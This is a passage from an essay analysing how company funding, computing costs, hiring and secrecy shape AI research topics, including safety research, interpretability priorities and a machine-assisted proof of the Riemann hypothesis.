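| A company among the funders (Gnewuch and colleagues) | Ten conferences, 2020 | 11% |
| A company employee among the authors (Brookings) | Leading conferences, 2020 | 38% |
| Either kind of tie (Birhane and colleagues) | Most cited papers, 2018 and 2019 | 79% |

When three Google employees write a paper together, Google pays for their salaries and computers, but the acknowledgements may name no funder because there is no grant to acknowledge. Gnewuch and colleagues' method would then count the paper as unfunded. The unfunded group therefore probably contains many papers that companies paid for entirely. This means the 11 percent mostly measures money that companies give to outsiders, and the comparison between company-funded and unfunded work is partly a comparison of one kind of company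 research with another. Classifying papers by their authors' employers can instead overstate company involvement, since one author with a part-time company post on a team of ten is enough for a paper to count as industrial.

The conference list also matters. Scopus did not include NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, so Gnewuch and colleagues had to substitute another.

Their data stop in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year. Competition between companies became much fiercer afterwards, and some had already stopped relying on conferences. Meta posted its LLaMA paper on a preprint server, and OpenAI published its GPT-4 report on its own website. The drop from 11 to 9 percent may therefore reflect companies publishing elsewhere rather than spending less. The study cannot show whether the gap in citations has since grown or closed.

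### Safety research before and after release

Safety research is a good place to look for a company's influence, because some findings would help sell its products and others would embarrass it. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and split credit proportionally for papers with authors from several institutions.

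About 16 percent of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 12 percent of the universities' papers. Companies concentrated on testing models and on alignment (training a model to behave as intended), both of which happen mostly before release. Research on bias came mainly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for terms linked to harm in use. The rates below are their counts divided by each group's total output.

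| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| False statements and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medical settings | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| All high-risk subjects | 44 | 61 |

Companies wrote about errors, which annoy paying customers, at twice the rate of universities, but about misinformation, which mainly hurts other people, at a third of the universities' rate. We would expect this from Nelson's reasoning about spillovers. However, the university rates are low too, and some rows are based on very few papers, with only six company papers on persuasion and flattery.

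Universities may neglect these subjects because they lack the data. Companies hold the records of what users ask and what models answer, and publishing those records could lead to lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give vetted researchers access under legal protection, much as American banks must report suspicious transactions but cannot be sued for doing so in good faith.

They also blame the ideas of people who look for danger inside the model because they fear that a future AI could escape human control. That explanation has little to do with profit. A company could also argue that catching a fault before release is better than studying the victims afterwards, and that its staff monitor products without writing papers about it.

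### Who else pays for safety research

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) names both OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the British government's Alignment Project as programmes that mainly supported technical research, leaving less for studies of how people use AI. Company money may therefore not fully explain the tilt towards technical work.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points mathematicians to four funders: the UK government's AI Security Institute and three private grantmakers, Coefficient Giving, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Two of the private grantmakers have ties to the AI industry through their main donors. Coefficient Giving's money comes largely from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both men were early investors in Anthropic.

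The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists new funding for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. The UK institute offered grants of up to £200,000 each, totalling £4 million. Anthropic committed $10 million to research on AI's economic effects. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to several causes, including AI resilience. The foundation is a charity, but much of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI, so it can give more when the company does well. The public contribution is tiny compared with the foundation's pledge, which leaves few funders who could pay for large studies that a company would dislike.

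### An 18-month horizon and a 167-year-old problem

Two decisions at Anthropic, made public within two weeks of each other, point in opposite directions. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey described new plans for the company's interpretability team, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had been aiming for a full explanation, and will now favour safety work that can be useful within 18 months.

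The choice gives critics of company research a strong example of a short horizon. An R01 grant can last five years, and nobody can promise a complete theory of neural networks by mid-2028. The team also gave scientific reasons for it. A full account had proved very hard to reach, while methods for translating a model's internal activity into text worked well enough for Anthropic to use them to monitor its products. If dangerous systems may arrive soon, a safety researcher at a charity might well make the same choice.

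Funders willing to wait for results could support the research the team has set aside. Many developers publish the numbers that define their models, so universities can study how those models work internally without training their own. Universities cannot do this with Anthropic's leading models.

The other case is mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

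Anthropic can't patent a theorem or charge for its use. Mathematicians had already worked out many results that hold if the hypothesis is true, and all of them can now rely on those results for free. Anyone with a computer can check the proof, so they don't have to trust Anthropic. The main private reward for a proof was the $1 million that a charity, the Clay Mathematics Institute, offered in 2000. Only the winner of a prize gets paid, so mathematicians who tried and failed had to cover their own costs.

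This was basic research by any definition, but Anthropic had its own reasons to pay for it. It sells Claude, and solving the most famous problem in mathematics is excellent advertising. Mathematics is also useful for training and testing AI because a computer can check the answers. Anthropic resembles Du Pont in Nelson's example, since a general improvement in reasoning helps it in many markets at once. Questions that a computer can't check, such as how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers over five years, appeal much less to AI developers.

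### Money, computers, people and secrecy

Company and university laboratories differ in several ways, any of which could explain a difference in the topics they study. Suppose 80 percent of computing-heavy projects and 30 percent of other projects study language models, regardless of who funds them. If 90 percent of company projects and 20 percent of university projects are computing-heavy, then 75 percent of company projects will study language models, compared with 40 percent of university projects. The 35-point gap would look like the influence of company money, even though no sponsor had steered anyone's choice of topic.

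Some evidence fits this account. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that computing-heavy papers, even those written by academics, cited university research less often than papers that needed little computing. The elite universities whose research Klinger and colleagues found so narrow are also the ones that can best afford computers, though they work closely with companies too. Deep learning spread partly because video-game chips happened to suit it. If a public agency had bought as many chips as Google, its scientists would probably have converged on similar methods.

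Hiring could produce the same pattern in two ways. Researchers may change subject after joining a company, or a company may hire people who already work on the subjects it wants. In the second case the researchers' interests don't change, but universities lose their experts in those subjects and the students those experts would have taught.

Published papers can give a misleading picture of company research because companies keep some of it secret. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that published research on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back papers for competitive reasons. Companies will look less commercial than they are if they publish safe, general work and hide work close to their products, but narrower than they are if they publish only their successes in language and vision and not their odd experiments.

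The remedy depends on the problem. Publicly funded computing would help with cost, and better-paid university posts would help with hiring, but neither would do much about a company that withholds its records. Independent grants are the natural remedy when sponsors prefer certain questions.

### Data that could tell them apart

Company grant programmes could provide the best test of whether the money itself changes what professors study. Because these programmes rank applicants, researchers could compare the later topics of professors who narrowly won with those of professors who narrowly lost, much as Azoulay and his colleagues did with NIH grants. If only the winners moved towards the sponsor's interests, the grant would be the likely cause.

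Public computing centres could test whether the cost of computing narrows AI research. Most receive more requests than they can meet, so a centre could allocate some of its time by lottery, as some funders already do with grants. If winners turned to large language models while losers kept their old subjects, access to computing power would explain part of the narrowing, even without company involvement.

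To study the effect of hiring, Klinger and colleagues suggest tracking researchers' topics before and after they move to industry. The comparison would be stronger if it included researchers who received similar offers but stayed in academia, because those who accept may already have been changing direction.

Conferences could require each paper to state who employed and funded its authors and how many chip-hours its experiments took. Researchers could then compare company and university papers that used the same amount of computing, which no study described here could do.

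Only companies can supply the evidence needed to show how much research they keep secret, which is a list of the projects they started, the papers their staff wrote, and the papers their managers stopped. They probably wouldn't publish such a list, but they could show it to an outside auditor who reported only totals, such as the share of finished papers on harm to users that the company blocked and the share of finished papers on better performance that it blocked.
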